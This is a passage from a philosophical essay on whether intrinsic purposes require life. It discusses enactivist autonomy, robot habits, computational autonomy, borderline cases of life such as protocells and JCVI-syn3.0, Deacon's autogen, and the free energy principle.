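The argument is reasonable as a prediction about engineering, but it only weakly supports a necessary condition. Nobody can yet see how to do without metabolism, but that could be because people know so little about building such systems. Tomczyk also observes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three criteria, which come from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, don't mention being alive. The further claim that only living things can meet them needs its own evidence.

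Thompson's position also poses a problem for the threshold at life as people usually state it. He defines life as autopoiesis plus adaptivity and says that an ant colony isn't autopoietic, so by his definition the colony itself isn't alive. But if it is autonomous and adaptive, it has purposes of its own. Tomczyk likewise argues that the enactive idea of agency can apply to groups and to systems that combine people with machines.

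A defender could replace the threshold with the claim that nothing has purposes of its own unless it has living parts. The defender may need something like this for ordinary animals too, because Thompson leaves open whether a multicellular organism is itself autopoietic or only depends on cells that are. If a dog only depends on autopoietic cells, then the dog as a whole is not alive by his definition.

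Wheeler suggests that a multicellular organism might inherit its intrinsic purposes from its cells, but a dog chasing a ball has a purpose that none of its cells has. Even if having purposes requires living parts, the organization of the whole dog must explain most of what its purposes are.

### Enrichment without a beginning

Wheeler thinks readers naturally take the "enrichment" in strong continuity to mean that living things began with non-mental properties, and that some developed minds as these properties became more elaborate. He argues that Thompson can't mean this.

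If autonomy doesn't require autopoiesis, life is cognition enriched by autopoiesis, which reverses the expected order. If autonomy does require autopoiesis, life and cognition are the same. Either way, every living thing already has a mind in Thompson's sense, and enrichment only turns simpler minds into more complex ones. Wheeler complains that this is close to panpsychism and hides the problem of how minds began.

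Wheeler sketches an alternative based on representation. The sex of a Mississippi alligator depends on the temperature of its nest as well as on what happens inside the egg, so genes have their effects only as part of a larger system. Similarly, a driver who follows road signs to San Jose relies on both a brain and a road. Wheeler suggests that genes and brains may both carry instructions that work only within such a larger system. Life and mind would then share a basic pattern, but this wouldn't imply that genes have minds.

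Thompson denies that he is a panpsychist. A soap bubble forms an individual, but it doesn't make sense of anything, because it doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings by any norm. He would now say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. He also rejects the idea that enrichment adds something to a simpler layer and leaves that layer unchanged. Human culture, for instance, affects almost every aspect of human metabolism.

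The new wording allows that some living things may lack cognition in a narrower sense, but Thompson says he doesn't intend it to mark a clean break in nature. It still treats sense-making, and so purpose, as present from the first adaptive cell. So enrichment describes how purposes develop once they exist, but it can't explain why they begin with that cell.

### Habits that sustain themselves

If metabolism is the only source of norms, an autonomous robot without a metabolism has nothing to succeed or fail at. Some enactivists have proposed habits, such as smoking, as a second source. Di Paolo was the first to propose giving robots self-sustaining patterns of behaviour instead of a metabolism.

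*Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barandiaran's 2008 definition of a habit. On this definition, a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that keeps itself going, because the stability of the behaviour and the stability of the mechanism producing it support each other. A path worn across a field is a little like this. Each walk flattens the grass, which makes the route more inviting the next day, and the path grows over if nobody uses it.

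Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a computer model of the idea in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They connected a simulated robot's sensors and motors to a controller that makes whatever the robot does more likely to happen again in similar circumstances. Under certain conditions, self-maintaining patterns of activity formed across the controller, the robot's body and its environment. The researchers argue that these patterns share properties with self-maintaining biological processes.

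A much simpler example shows how a habit can have something like a viability boundary. Suppose that a robot's habit of following walls has a strength *h*, that the robot follows walls on any day when *h* is at least 5, and that doing so adds 1. Each day the habit also loses a tenth of its strength:

*h*(next day) = 0.9*h* + 1 if the robot follows a wall, and 0.9*h* if it doesn't.

When the habit's strength is 10, it loses 1 and gains 1 each day, so it stays at 10. If someone removes the walls for six days, the strength falls to about 5.3. When the walls return, the robot resumes the habit, and the strength climbs back towards 10. After seven days without walls, the strength is about 4.8, and the robot never follows a wall again, although it is undamaged.

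This habit is precarious, and it lasts only because of the behaviour it produces. It isn't adaptive, because nothing in the robot detects when the habit is weakening and responds by looking for a wall. A designer could add such a search, and its standard of success would be whether the habit continued.

It would still be unclear whose standard that was. A smoking habit can persist even though it harms the smoker, so what sustains a habit isn't always good for the person who has it. A group of habits that support one another, so that losing one endangers the rest, would be a better candidate for an agent than any single habit.

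The smoker is also alive. The example supports the claim that a living thing can have norms that its metabolism doesn't set, but it doesn't show that such norms could exist in something without a metabolism. The decay in my wall-following robot is also just a line in a program. If someone deleted it, the habit would last forever without the robot doing anything. Nobody could remove decay from a cell this way, because its parts break down for physical reasons.

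### Could a program qualify?

In 2000 the philosopher Margaret Boden objected to virtual life because a simulated creature has no physical boundary. This is a good reason to deny that the creature is autopoietic, since autopoiesis by definition takes place in physical space. But the lack of a physical boundary counts against the creature having purposes only if purposes require autopoiesis, which is the point in dispute.

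Thompson similarly says that a program simulating a minimal self-producing system is a mathematical model of autopoiesis, not an actual case. But some simulations are also real cases of what they simulate. A simulated abacus really adds numbers, for example, though a simulated pump moves no water. Varela's phrase "in whatever domain they exist" suggests that a simulated system could really be autonomous, but Thompson requires an autonomous system to hold itself together against physical decay, which suggests that simulating autonomy does not produce it.

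Varela himself used a program called Bittorio to illustrate autonomy. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes it as a ring of simulated cells that update by a simple rule. Certain sequences of outside events shift Bittorio between stable patterns, so it responds selectively to its surroundings. Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch presented it in *The Embodied Mind* as a minimal autonomous system, although they didn't think it had meaningful experience.

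Bittorio is closed in the sense that each of its operations leads from one of its own states to another. Even numbers are closed under addition in the same sense, because adding two of them always gives another even number. A system can be closed in this sense without doing anything to stay in existence.

The same ambiguity affects a more ambitious argument. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue that a physically built Turing machine meets two classical criteria for autonomy, structural determinism and operational closure. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules.

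Structural determinism, the dependence of a system's responses on its own make-up, can't distinguish autonomous systems from others, since Maturana thought every physical system has it. The argument therefore depends on closure. One can easily see a loop in a Turing machine, since what it writes and where it moves affect what it reads next, which in turn affects what it does next.

If Varela's first condition concerns only operations, Villalobos and Dewhurst have a good case, because the machine's operations bring about further operations. But they don't produce the tape or the reading head, and both would remain if the machine stopped. Applying the condition only to operations would also admit the thermostat, which enactivists want to exclude, because its switching forms a similar loop.

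*Conscious enactive computation* (2018) tries to improve the argument by looking at the closed paths that simple automata take through their possible states. A traffic light follows such a path from green to amber to red and back to green. Its lamps don't depend on the cycle to exist, so this change doesn't address precariousness.

Villalobos and Dewhurst recognize the problem and briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. In *Enactivism computation and autonomy*, Dewhurst adds that enactivists may have other reasons to oppose computational accounts of cognition.

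Ordinary computer memory suggests what a precarious machine might be like. It stores information as small electric charges that soon leak away, so a circuit has to keep rewriting them. Suppose a program had to do this rewriting itself. It would have to keep running to preserve the instructions it needs in order to run. This decay would be physical, unlike the decay in the wall-following example.

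An enactivist could object that the program neither makes nor repairs the processor that does its work, whereas a cell makes the enzymes that do its work. This difference is serious, but it is one of organization. A machine that built and repaired its own working parts would not differ from a cell in this way, whatever those parts were made of.

### Arguments from computability

A more general objection is that no program could have the organization of a living thing, because that organization isn't computable. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, among others, argues roughly this. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands report a related proposal that autopoietic systems are a subset of the "metabolism-repair" systems defined by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and that no Turing machine can simulate either kind.

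Even if that claim is correct, it doesn't follow that a program can't have purposes. A program that can't reproduce an organism's organization might still be autonomous in some other way. The conclusion also requires the premise that purposes depend on the particular feature that programs can't reproduce.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands don't think anyone has ruled programs out. They argue that autonomy can be formalized, because a system has to respond consistently to survive, and consistent responses follow regularities that an algorithm can describe. They add that describing something with an algorithm doesn't make it a computer. For example, a program can model a steam engine's governor, but the governor's own motion is produced by its weights and joints.

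In an earlier paper, *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands propose "protocognition" for the intelligent behaviour of autonomous systems that aren't alive. Their examples include certain chemical objects and patterns in the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours. They reserve "cognition" for living things and doubt that every living thing has a mind. Their work therefore supports autonomy without life more than it supports a threshold at life.

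Consistency does not establish computability, since a process can be reliable enough for survival and still contain something that no algorithm reproduces exactly. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands treat the existence of such a component as a hypothesis, and they think it would have to be very small because a large disturbance would destroy the system. Mathematicians have proved that some models of physical systems contain undecidable problems, but those proofs rely on infinities that may not exist in nature.

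They also suggest that if every cognitive process is computable, our experience of agency must be false, because a mind could never interrupt the chain of causes. That follows only if acting means interrupting causes. In Di Paolo's account, an agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and this definition doesn't require the regulation to be uncomputable.

Their most interesting evidence comes from an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to develop circuits directly on a transistor chip. The circuits steered a robot by vision and exploited physical peculiarities of the chip. Performance fell sharply when the researchers moved a circuit to another chip, or even to a different part of the same one. The researchers also derived algorithmic equivalents of the circuit, but these did not produce the same behaviour.

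The failure is weak evidence that the circuits did anything uncomputable, because the equivalents may have left out some of the relevant physics. The circuits also weren't alive. If purposes did depend on physical effects that no program can capture, ordinary software would lack purposes, but a non-living machine that used those effects might have them.

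## Where life itself begins

If the strict reading is right, only living things can have purposes of their own, so the threshold depends on where life begins. Many scientists doubt that life begins at any exact point. Whether this rules out a sharp threshold depends on which of two senses of "sharp" we mean.

### Two senses of "sharp"

A line can be sharp because it has no borderline cases, like a speed limit of 50 km/h, even though driving at 51 is hardly different from driving at 50. A line can also be sharp because it marks a difference in kind. A colony and an independent state differ in kind, since only the state makes laws on its own authority. But during a war of independence, there may be years when nobody can say which one a territory is.

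Enactivists who set organisms apart from machines need the second kind of sharpness. They can admit that some chemical systems are borderline cases of life, as long as they also admit that it is unclear whether those systems have purposes. They could still claim that nothing clearly non-living has purposes to any degree.

This defence works only if some things are not alive at all, however blurred the boundary. If life fades out between loose chemistry and the first cells, stones and thermostats are still not alive. But if everything were alive to some degree, there would be no threshold at life.

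### Systems near the edge

A candle flame vaporizes the wax it burns, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane likewise draws in the warm, moist air that powers it. But neither has parts that make one another, and neither does anything different when its supplies run low.

Some oil droplets move in a way that resembles foraging. In *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil–Water Interface*, Hanczyc and colleagues (2007) put droplets containing a reactive compound, oleic anhydride, into alkaline water. The compound reacts with water at the droplet's surface to form a soap-like substance, and uneven surface tension then sets the oil circulating and pushes the droplet along. The reaction leaves more acidic water behind as the droplet moves into fresh solution. But the droplet carries its fuel inside it, and moving only helps to use that fuel up. When the fuel runs out, the droplet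 stops moving but remains intact.

A virus has genes but no metabolism. The cell it infects makes the parts for new viruses, and the coat proteins then assemble by themselves. Outside a cell, a virus particle lasts because its parts are fairly stable, and it does nothing to maintain them.

Protocells are compartments with some but not all features of cells. Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025) describe an example in *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization in fully abiotic, artificial and synthetic cells*. They shone green light on a mixture with no biological ingredients. The light started a reaction that built longer molecules, each with one part that attracts water and another that repels it. These molecules gathered into hollow bubbles called vesicles. The vesicles grew as the reaction continued inside them, then released some of their contents, which formed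 new vesicles. The new vesicles varied and loosely inherited some of this variation.

Researchers have also studied where life begins by starting with a living cell and removing genes. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison and colleagues (2016) at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) started with a bacterium that had a chemically synthesized genome of 901 genes. They disrupted its genes to find out which it could do without, then built smaller genomes in eight segments. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has about 531,000 base pairs (the units of DNA) and 473 genes, including 149 whose function the team could not identify. It doubles in about three hours, compared with about one for the original bacterium.

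Their first design did not produce a living cell, partly because they had not recognized a class of "quasi-essential" genes. A cell can survive without such a gene but grows poorly. So even genes don't divide cleanly into those that life requires and those it doesn't.

| System | Makes its own working parts? | Makes its own boundary? | Regulates itself to stay viable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame or hurricane | No | No, though it sustains its own shape | No |
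| Autocatalytic set in a test tube | Yes | No | No |
| Self-moving oil droplet | No | Only adds to its surface | No, since it would exist without moving |
| Virus particle outside a cell | No | No | No |
| Light-driven vesicles of 2025 | Only in part | Yes, from molecules supplied to it | No |
| JCVI-syn3.0 | Yes, from a rich broth | Yes, partly from ready-made fats | Only internally, since it can't swim |

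JCVI-syn3.0, in the last row, is a difficult case for Thompson and Di Paolo, who require adaptivity as well as self-production. Biologists do not doubt that it is alive. But it has no flagella, so any adaptivity it has must lie in how it regulates its internal chemistry, and it is hard to say how much of that regulation counts as detecting and correcting a dangerous trend.

### Whether autopoiesis can begin gradually

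The vesicles seem to be partly autopoietic. Maturana and Varela thought this impossible because they held that there is no autopoietic unit until the network closes. They describe three kinds of relation that a cell maintains by producing molecules. One determines which molecules are next to which, another determines which molecules the cell makes, and the last determines how fast and in what order the reactions run. All three occur throughout chemistry. Autopoiesis begins when they connect in a way that keeps producing the connection.

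The argument doesn't rule out borderline cases of autopoiesis, though Maturana and Varela thought it did. "A system is autopoietic or it isn't" is true in the same way as "a man is bald or he isn't", and plenty of men are borderline cases. Ruling out borderline autopoiesis would require showing that it is always clear whether a network makes its own boundary.

Imagine a membrane that loses a tenth of its molecules every hour and bursts if it has fewer than 50 thousand. The surroundings supply *s* thousand molecules an hour, and a network of reactions inside makes another *m* thousand. The membrane settles at the size where its losses equal its supply:

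0.1 × size = *s* + *m*, so size = 10(*s* + *m*).

If *s* is 4 and *m* is 6, the membrane settles at 100 thousand molecules. Without the network it would shrink towards 40 thousand and burst. If *s* is 6 and *m* is 4, it also settles at 100 thousand, but without the network it would settle at 60 thousand and survive. In the first case the membrane exists because of the network, and in the second the network only makes it bigger.

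That is a difference in kind, and the change comes when *s* is 5, but the boundary is slightly blurred because molecules arrive and leave at random. If *s* is very slightly above 5, a membrane without the network will eventually fall below 50 thousand by chance and burst. Whether it "needs" the network then depends on how long we expect it to last, which the chemistry doesn't determine.

Maturana and Varela also ask separately which chemical processes could form an autopoietic unit and which natural conditions would bring those processes together. Life on Earth uses nucleic acids and proteins, but they say this doesn't show that only those would work. The necessary conditions could have taken a long time to develop, even if life itself began suddenly.

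### Life in degrees

Other writers think that being alive is a matter of degree. Malaterre (2010), in *Lifeness signatures and the roots of the tree of life*, argues that the roots of the tree of life extend well below the ancestral organisms biologists usually mention, to much simpler "protoliving systems", and below these gradually merge into non-living matter along several functional dimensions.

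In the same year, Bruylants, Bartik and Reisse (2010) claimed that it is impossible to define a natural frontier between living and non-living systems. They recommended fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a class to a degree between 0 and 1. A stone might belong to the class of living things to degree 0, a bacterium to degree 1 and a virus to some degree in between. In a later article (2011), they added that any such scale has to be conventional and will depend on current scientific knowledge.

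Because the scale depends partly on convention, it is a poor guide to purposes. If a virus is alive to degree 0.4 partly because scientists agreed on a convention, it would be strange for that convention to also give it four-tenths of a bacterium's purposes.

Malaterre and Chartier (2019), in *Beyond categorical definitions of life*, tried to base a scale of how alive things are on evidence, using software to find recurring topics in more than 30,000 scientific articles. They identified eight clusters of properties. Two concern metabolism and catalysis, and three others concern genetics, the ability to evolve, and structure. The remaining three, to their surprise, concern interactions with the environment. Viruses come out as less alive than bacteria, as most people would expect. The method shows how scientists describe things, which is some evidence of what those things are like. But it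 can't show which clusters matter to having a purpose.

When a scale of life combines several dimensions, the ranking depends on how much each dimension counts. Suppose a virus scores 0.9 for genetics and 0 for metabolism, while a flame scores 0 for genetics and 0.5 for metabolism. If the two dimensions count equally, the virus is more alive, by 0.45 to 0.25. If metabolism counts for four-fifths of the total, the flame is more alive, by 0.4 to 0.18. Enactivists care about self-maintenance and would give heredity little weight, so a virus's genes would bring it little closer to having purposes.

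Some doubts about where life begins may come from how we use the word "alive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading textbook definitions of life charitably as prototypes, which list features that most, but not all, living things have. On that reading, "alive" could have borderline cases even if the property that gives things purposes had none. A defender of the threshold could then drop the word and say that purposes begin with adaptive self-production, but would still have to show that this is the property that gives things purposes.

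### García-Valdecasas's objections

The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas agrees with enactivists that organisms have purposes and that purposes began with a change in kind. But in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), he argues that neither autopoiesis nor closure of constraints, the organizational theorists' rival condition, explains what that change was.

García-Valdecasas begins with autocatalysis, in which, for example, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set produces and regenerates itself, yet nobody thinks it has purposes. Maturana and Varela don't count it as living because it doesn't make its own container, but García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary. Varela had said that a thing is living because of the process that constitutes it, whatever its materials. If a physical boundary is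 only one of the materials, its absence shouldn't matter.

But a cell's other reactions depend on the process of making the membrane, so a boundary is more than a material. The definition García-Valdecasas quotes is also Varela's three-part definition of autonomy in general. His objection is therefore a problem for those who, like Wheeler, think autonomy without a self-made boundary is enough for purposes. It is less of a problem for Thompson, who also requires adaptivity, because nothing in the set of A, B and C detects that its raw materials are running out.

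He also objects that these theories leave unexplained who benefits. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is good for the bacterium. In the autocatalytic set, each new A is a different molecule from the old one, so the old one gains nothing. The "set" and the "type" of molecule are abstractions, and he doesn't think an abstraction can benefit.

García-Valdecasas makes the same objection to closure of constraints. If an organism's parts maintain one another, each is necessary for the others, but it doesn't follow that any of them exists for the organism's sake. Hearts, for example, are necessary for heart attacks but don't exist for the sake of them. He thinks a real individual also needs a higher-order constraint that holds the network together and resists its breakup.

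The last objection comes from thermodynamics. A thin layer of oil heated from below can organize itself into a regular pattern of circulating cells, called Bénard cells. These carry heat upwards faster than still oil would, which helps to even out the temperature difference that drives them. García-Valdecasas thinks that self-organized systems generally undermine the conditions they need in this way because, according to the principle of maximum entropy production, they create order by using up energy or material as fast as they can.

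If an autocatalytic set starts with one molecule and doubles every hour, and there is enough raw material for 1,000 more, it will use up the material during the tenth hour. A living thing, by contrast, has to avoid exhausting what sustains it.

García-Valdecasas's own solution is Terrence Deacon's "autogen", a hypothetical virus-like system that needs no host. It combines an autocatalytic set with a shell. The catalysis produces, as a by-product, molecules that assemble into shells. These tend to form where the catalysis is fastest, so they enclose the catalysts and stop the reaction early. If a shell closes after six hours in the example above, the set has used only 63 units of raw material and 937 are left. If the shell later breaks, catalysis starts again and builds one or more new shells. Each process prevents the other from running to exhaustion. Flames, tornados and autocatalytic sets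 have no such check, so García-Valdecasas denies that they have purposes. In *Origins of biological teleology* (2024), García-Valdecasas and Deacon consider the autogen detailed enough for chemists to build and call it a proof of principle for a simple form of purpose.

The autogen has its own problems. A closed autogen is inert and lasts because its shell is stable, much as a crystal does, so it isn't precarious in the enactivists' sense until something breaks it. It is also hard to identify the beneficiary of an autogen's activity. If a broken autogen reassembles from fresh molecules into two, it is unclear which of them the earlier activity was for, and García-Valdecasas has already rejected the answer that it was for the type. He admits that Deacon's original model did not treat individuality as central.

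The thermodynamic principle is also open to dispute. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami report simulations in which some systems favour the state with the highest entropy production, but also counterexamples. They add that nobody has settled where to draw the boundary of the system whose entropy production is supposedly maximised. They do accept García-Valdecasas's point about organisms, since a living thing that always used up energy as fast as possible would soon die.

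Froese and colleagues also reject the autogen as an account of purpose. They propose that behaviour directed at an end must, in principle, differ measurably from behaviour that isn't. If the autogen's constraints already explain everything it does, having a purpose makes no further difference to its behaviour. This test is very demanding, and someone who thinks that having a purpose consists in having the right constraints has no reason to accept it.

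### What the organizational theorists can reply

The main statement of the organizational view, *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2017, well before these objections, but it contains answers to several of them. Mossio and Bich (2014) agree that a circular process isn't enough. Water runs down a river, evaporates, falls as rain and fills the river again, but the water cycle didn't make the slope that directs the river. Although the river does carve its bed, the cycle would exist even if the river didn't do so. In a closed organization, by contrast, the activity maintains at least some of the constraints that make it possible.

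This excludes a simple autocatalytic reaction in a test tube, because the glass is an outside constraint. But Mossio and Bich also mention autocatalytic sets as theoretical and computational models of closure. They know of no clear example in non-biological chemistry. They think a real one would have to be so complex that it would be "at the edge" of biology, and they would accept that it had an intrinsic purpose. It is reasonable for them to count this borderline case of life as a case of purpose.

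They could say that the beneficiary is the organization as a whole, since they define its goal as the conditions of its own existence. The organization continues because of the activity, but this answer still assumes that continuing is good for it. García-Valdecasas makes a similar assumption when he defines the target state as the one in which the system keeps its capacity for self-repair and self-regulation, without showing why keeping that capacity is good.

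Bich has since criticized the organizational account himself. He now thinks that closure of constraints, with its focus on self-production, is too narrow to explain the variety of purposeful behaviour in living things. His objection differs from García-Valdecasas's, but both imply that closure alone doesn't explain enough.

Mossio and Bich say that an organism's constraints channel part of the energy flowing through it into work that maintains those constraints. They are less sure about flames and hurricanes. Some researchers think a flame helps maintain the conditions it needs, while others think its surroundings fully determine what it does. Mossio and Bich say that if the first group is right, the consistent conclusion is that flames are "minimally teleological".

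This concession is a bigger problem for a threshold at life than a vague boundary would be. On their account, a flame is clearly not alive, because it has no closure and its parts have no functions. If it still has a minimal purpose, then purposes begin below life, even if everything with closure differs in kind from a flame. García-Valdecasas avoids this result by requiring processes that hold one another back, and enactivists can avoid it by requiring adaptivity.

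### How far a data centre is from the edge

Nobody can say exactly where life begins, but the borderline cases lie between loose chemistry and cells, and a data centre isn't one of them. Factories make its processors, technicians replace them when they fail, and builders put up its walls. If its programs stopped for a month, the building and the machines would still be there.

Someone who thinks a data centre is closer to life has to argue for a different condition, such as autonomy in any material, or for a scale that counts other properties. On a scale like Malaterre and Chartier's, a data centre might score above zero for its interactions with its environment. That would make it a little more lifelike than a stone, but it would have purposes of its own only if purposes depend on those interactions. The concession about flames doesn't help the case much either. If a flame qualifies, it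 is because its heat keeps it burning, whereas a data centre's computing doesn't generate the electricity it runs on.

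## Accounts that extend the scale below life

Mossio and Bich would attribute a minimal purpose to a flame only if the flame turned out to help maintain the conditions it needs. Other theorists use concepts that apply to non-living things from the start, which puts a clock or a thermostat on the same scale as a bacterium. The most general of these concepts come from the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed it as a theory of the brain, then extended it to organisms and eventually to anything that persists.

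### Expected states and Markov blankets

A living person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees Celsius and hardly ever 45, because at 45 the person would probably die. Someone who recorded it over many lifetimes could work out how probable each value was. The "surprisal" of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln *p*, so improbable states have high surprisal whether or not anyone feels surprised.

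Suppose a system spends 99 per cent of its time in a safe state and 1 per cent in a dangerous one. The surprisal of the safe state is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and that of the dangerous state is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The average over time is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.06. A system that spent half its time in each state would average 0.69. This average is the system's entropy, so a system that keeps to a small range of states has low entropy. Friston describes a lasting system as keeping itself in "expected" states, meaning the states that a system of that kind usually occupies.

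A system can't calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to take account of every way its surroundings might affect it. Free energy is a quantity that it could in principle calculate:

free energy = surprisal + gap, where the gap is never negative.

Surprisal cannot exceed free energy, so lowering free energy lowers the maximum possible surprisal. The difference between the two measures how far the system's implicit estimate of its surroundings is from the best estimate its evidence allows.

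To apply this to anything, one first has to separate the system from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of states that does so statistically. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help them predict the inside:

*p*(inside | blanket, outside) = *p*(inside | blanket).

If the weather affects a sealed room only by warming or cooling its walls, a weather report won't improve your prediction of the room's temperature once you know how warm the walls are. The blanket includes sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

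In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá explains that a system can reduce free energy in two ways. It can change its internal states to fit the evidence, which the theory calls perception, or change its surroundings to fit those states, which it calls action. On this description, *E. coli* "expects" plenty of sugar and swims until its surroundings match that expectation.

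The free energy principle is attractive to people who think life and mind are continuous, since the same quantity describes both staying alive and perceiving. But its derivation applies to anything that lasts and has a Markov blanket, whether or not it is alive.

### Whether the principle ties mind to life

Kirchhoff and Froese (2017), in *Where There is Life There is Mind*, find that free-energy theorists disagree about whether only living things have minds. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks a mind needs internal states that represent the world accurately or inaccurately, which would exclude bacteria but allow an artificial system to have a mind. Piekarski, in *The dispute over the continuity of life and mind*, defends a similar view against Kirchhoff and Froese. Friston, however, has written that systems that don't minimize free energy cannot exist. If minimizing it were enough for having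 a mind, everything that lasts would have one.

Kirchhoff and Froese look for another condition in the theory that would limit which systems it covers. Ergodicity is too broad. It roughly means that a system keeps returning to the same states in stable proportions, and repeated tosses of a fair coin qualify because the proportion of heads settles at a half. Requiring a Markov blanket would, they think, exclude a candle flame, whose states change too quickly to sustain one, but it still admits pendulum clocks. When two such clocks synchronize, the theory can describe each as inferring what the other is doing, although their physical coupling seems to explain the synchrony more simply.

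They conclude that minimizing free energy is necessary but not sufficient for having a mind, and they take the missing conditions, autopoiesis and adaptivity, from enactivism. They repeat the enactivist point that a thermostat's standard comes from its designers and users, but acknowledge that a malfunctioning thermostat may overheat and fall apart. They answer that it doesn't produce itself, and an enactivist would say the same about the Arctic thermostat that has to keep its own circuits warm.

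So their threshold at life depends on the enactivists' premise about self-production, which the free energy principle does not independently support. Kirchhoff (2018) relies less on that premise in *Autopoiesis, free energy, and the life-mind continuity thesis*. According to Bogotá, he argues there that the theory of autopoiesis focuses too much on the organism's interior to explain cognition easily.

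In their 2017 account, Kirchhoff and Froese think that the ability to detect and avoid a danger before it becomes fatal is too complex to have appeared with the first living thing, and that it took a history of selection. The first organisms would then have had something at stake in surviving, but their behaviour wouldn't yet have been directed at particular outcomes. If purposiveness requires such direction, it began some time after life did.

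Wiese and Friston (2021), in *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind*, start from the same principle but, as Oest notes, deny that strong continuity makes life necessary for mind. Neither of their definitions of continuity rules out a mind that isn't alive. They define weak continuity as the claim that every living system has a basic mind, which is the converse of Godfrey-Smith's claim that everything with a mind is alive. They define strong continuity as the claim that the concepts that suffice to explain basic minds are also central to understanding minds that represent things.

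They argue that we can describe every living system *as if* it represented its surroundings, and that genuine representation can develop from this as-if kind. They also say that all self-organizing systems in a suitable steady state "can be cast as minimising prediction error". The as-if description therefore applies to many non-living things too, so something else must distinguish organisms from them.

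Wiese and Friston's first submission mentioned that some other systems dissipate rapidly. A reviewer replied that some candles burn for days, while some mayflies live for 24 hours. The reviewer added that a candle flame keeps returning to the same states and maintains the processes that keep it burning. A flame that burned for a century would be no closer to having a purpose, so duration seems to be the wrong way to distinguish living things from flames anyway.

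Using the free energy principle to explain purposes raises a deeper problem. The principle analyses what it is for a system to exist in terms of minimizing surprisal. It doesn't claim that systems minimize surprisal *in order to* survive, a point of Hohwy's that Wiese and Friston quote. Survival is then a condition that a system meets for as long as it lasts, and something more is needed to make it a goal.

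Surprisal comes in degrees, but the principle doesn't by itself provide the graded standard that bare self-production lacks, because improbable states aren't always bad. For a person, a temperature of 39 degrees has higher surprisal than one of 37 and is also worse. But someone who recovers after twenty years of illness enters a state that has been very rare for them. A defender could use the probabilities for healthy members of the species instead, but then the standard depends on what counts as healthy, which needs its own explanation. Nor are improbable states bad for every kind of thing, since a pebble in a furnace is in a very improbable state for a pebble but isn't worse off.

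### Pebbles with blankets

*Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff 2021) uses a pebble as its main example. We can treat the molecules on the pebble's surface as sensory states, the layer just beneath as active states and the rest as internal states. Heat and pressure reach the inside through the surface, and the pebble affects its surroundings by releasing heat or obstructing its neighbours. Under this partition the pebble has a Markov blanket, so we can describe it as minimizing free energy and inferring its surroundings. If fitting that description were enough for having purposes, pebbles would have purposes.

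One of several ways Friston distinguishes organisms from pebbles is by their information length, which van Es and Kirchhoff explain as roughly the range of states a system can occupy while staying intact. A pebble has a small range. But a shingle beach also has a Markov blanket, and it contains a huge number of pebbles that respond differently to heat and waves. They suggest that the information length of a large enough non-living system might begin to resemble a bacterium's.

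They object that this gives only a difference of degree. That objection isn't decisive for someone who thinks purposiveness has no lower limit, and they concede that a grey area is not a fault in itself. A more serious problem is that information length could rank systems in the wrong order. If it measured purposiveness, adding enough pebbles to a beach might make the beach more purposive than a bacterium.

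Another distinction relies on steady states that need a continuous flow of energy or matter. This does exclude a pebble, which needs no such flow to remain a pebble. But many non-living things are in such states, and the requirement may fit organisms badly. A butterfly that has just left its cocoon is in very different states from those it was in as a caterpillar, and it won't return to those earlier states.

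Bogotá reports that in 2022 Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer criticized attempts to combine the two approaches. They argued that these attempts rest on misunderstandings of central enactivist ideas and that the two have fundamentally different conceptions of life. On the enactivist view, an organism's history can change which states it needs and what it is sensitive to. A theory that describes the organism as settling into a fixed pattern of states leaves this out.

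In reply, Bogotá points to a newer, path-based version of the free energy principle. It describes which course a system is likely to take through its possible states, without assuming that the system settles into a fixed distribution over them. This should make the butterfly easier to describe. But dropping an assumption doesn't help exclude pebbles, because a theory with fewer requirements applies to at least as many things.

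Bogotá avoids the difficulty by using the principle only to model organisms, not to define life or mind. This seems to me the most defensible use of it. The same equations of motion describe a falling cat and a falling stone, but that doesn't show that the stone has purposes. Used this way, the principle neither draws nor removes a threshold at life, and whether a system has purposes of its own depends on facts about it that the model doesn't supply.

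Van Es and Kirchhoff propose excluding the pebble by using the enactivist notion of autonomy, which requires a network of precarious, mutually dependent processes. A cell has such a network, but a pebble in a river doesn't. The current carries the pebble along and collisions with other stones wear it down, but this wear doesn't keep the water flowing or the pebble moving.

This test excludes the pebble, but it doesn't restrict purposes to living things. A running car's engine and fuel pump also keep each other going. To exclude the car, the test must also require, as Maturana and Varela did, that the processes make the parts they use. Even then, an autocatalytic set might pass. Van Es and Kirchhoff present autonomy as the difference between living and non-living systems, but they analyse only a cell and a pebble in detail. Their proposal draws the line at a kind of organization, and they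 would need a further argument to show that only living things can have it.

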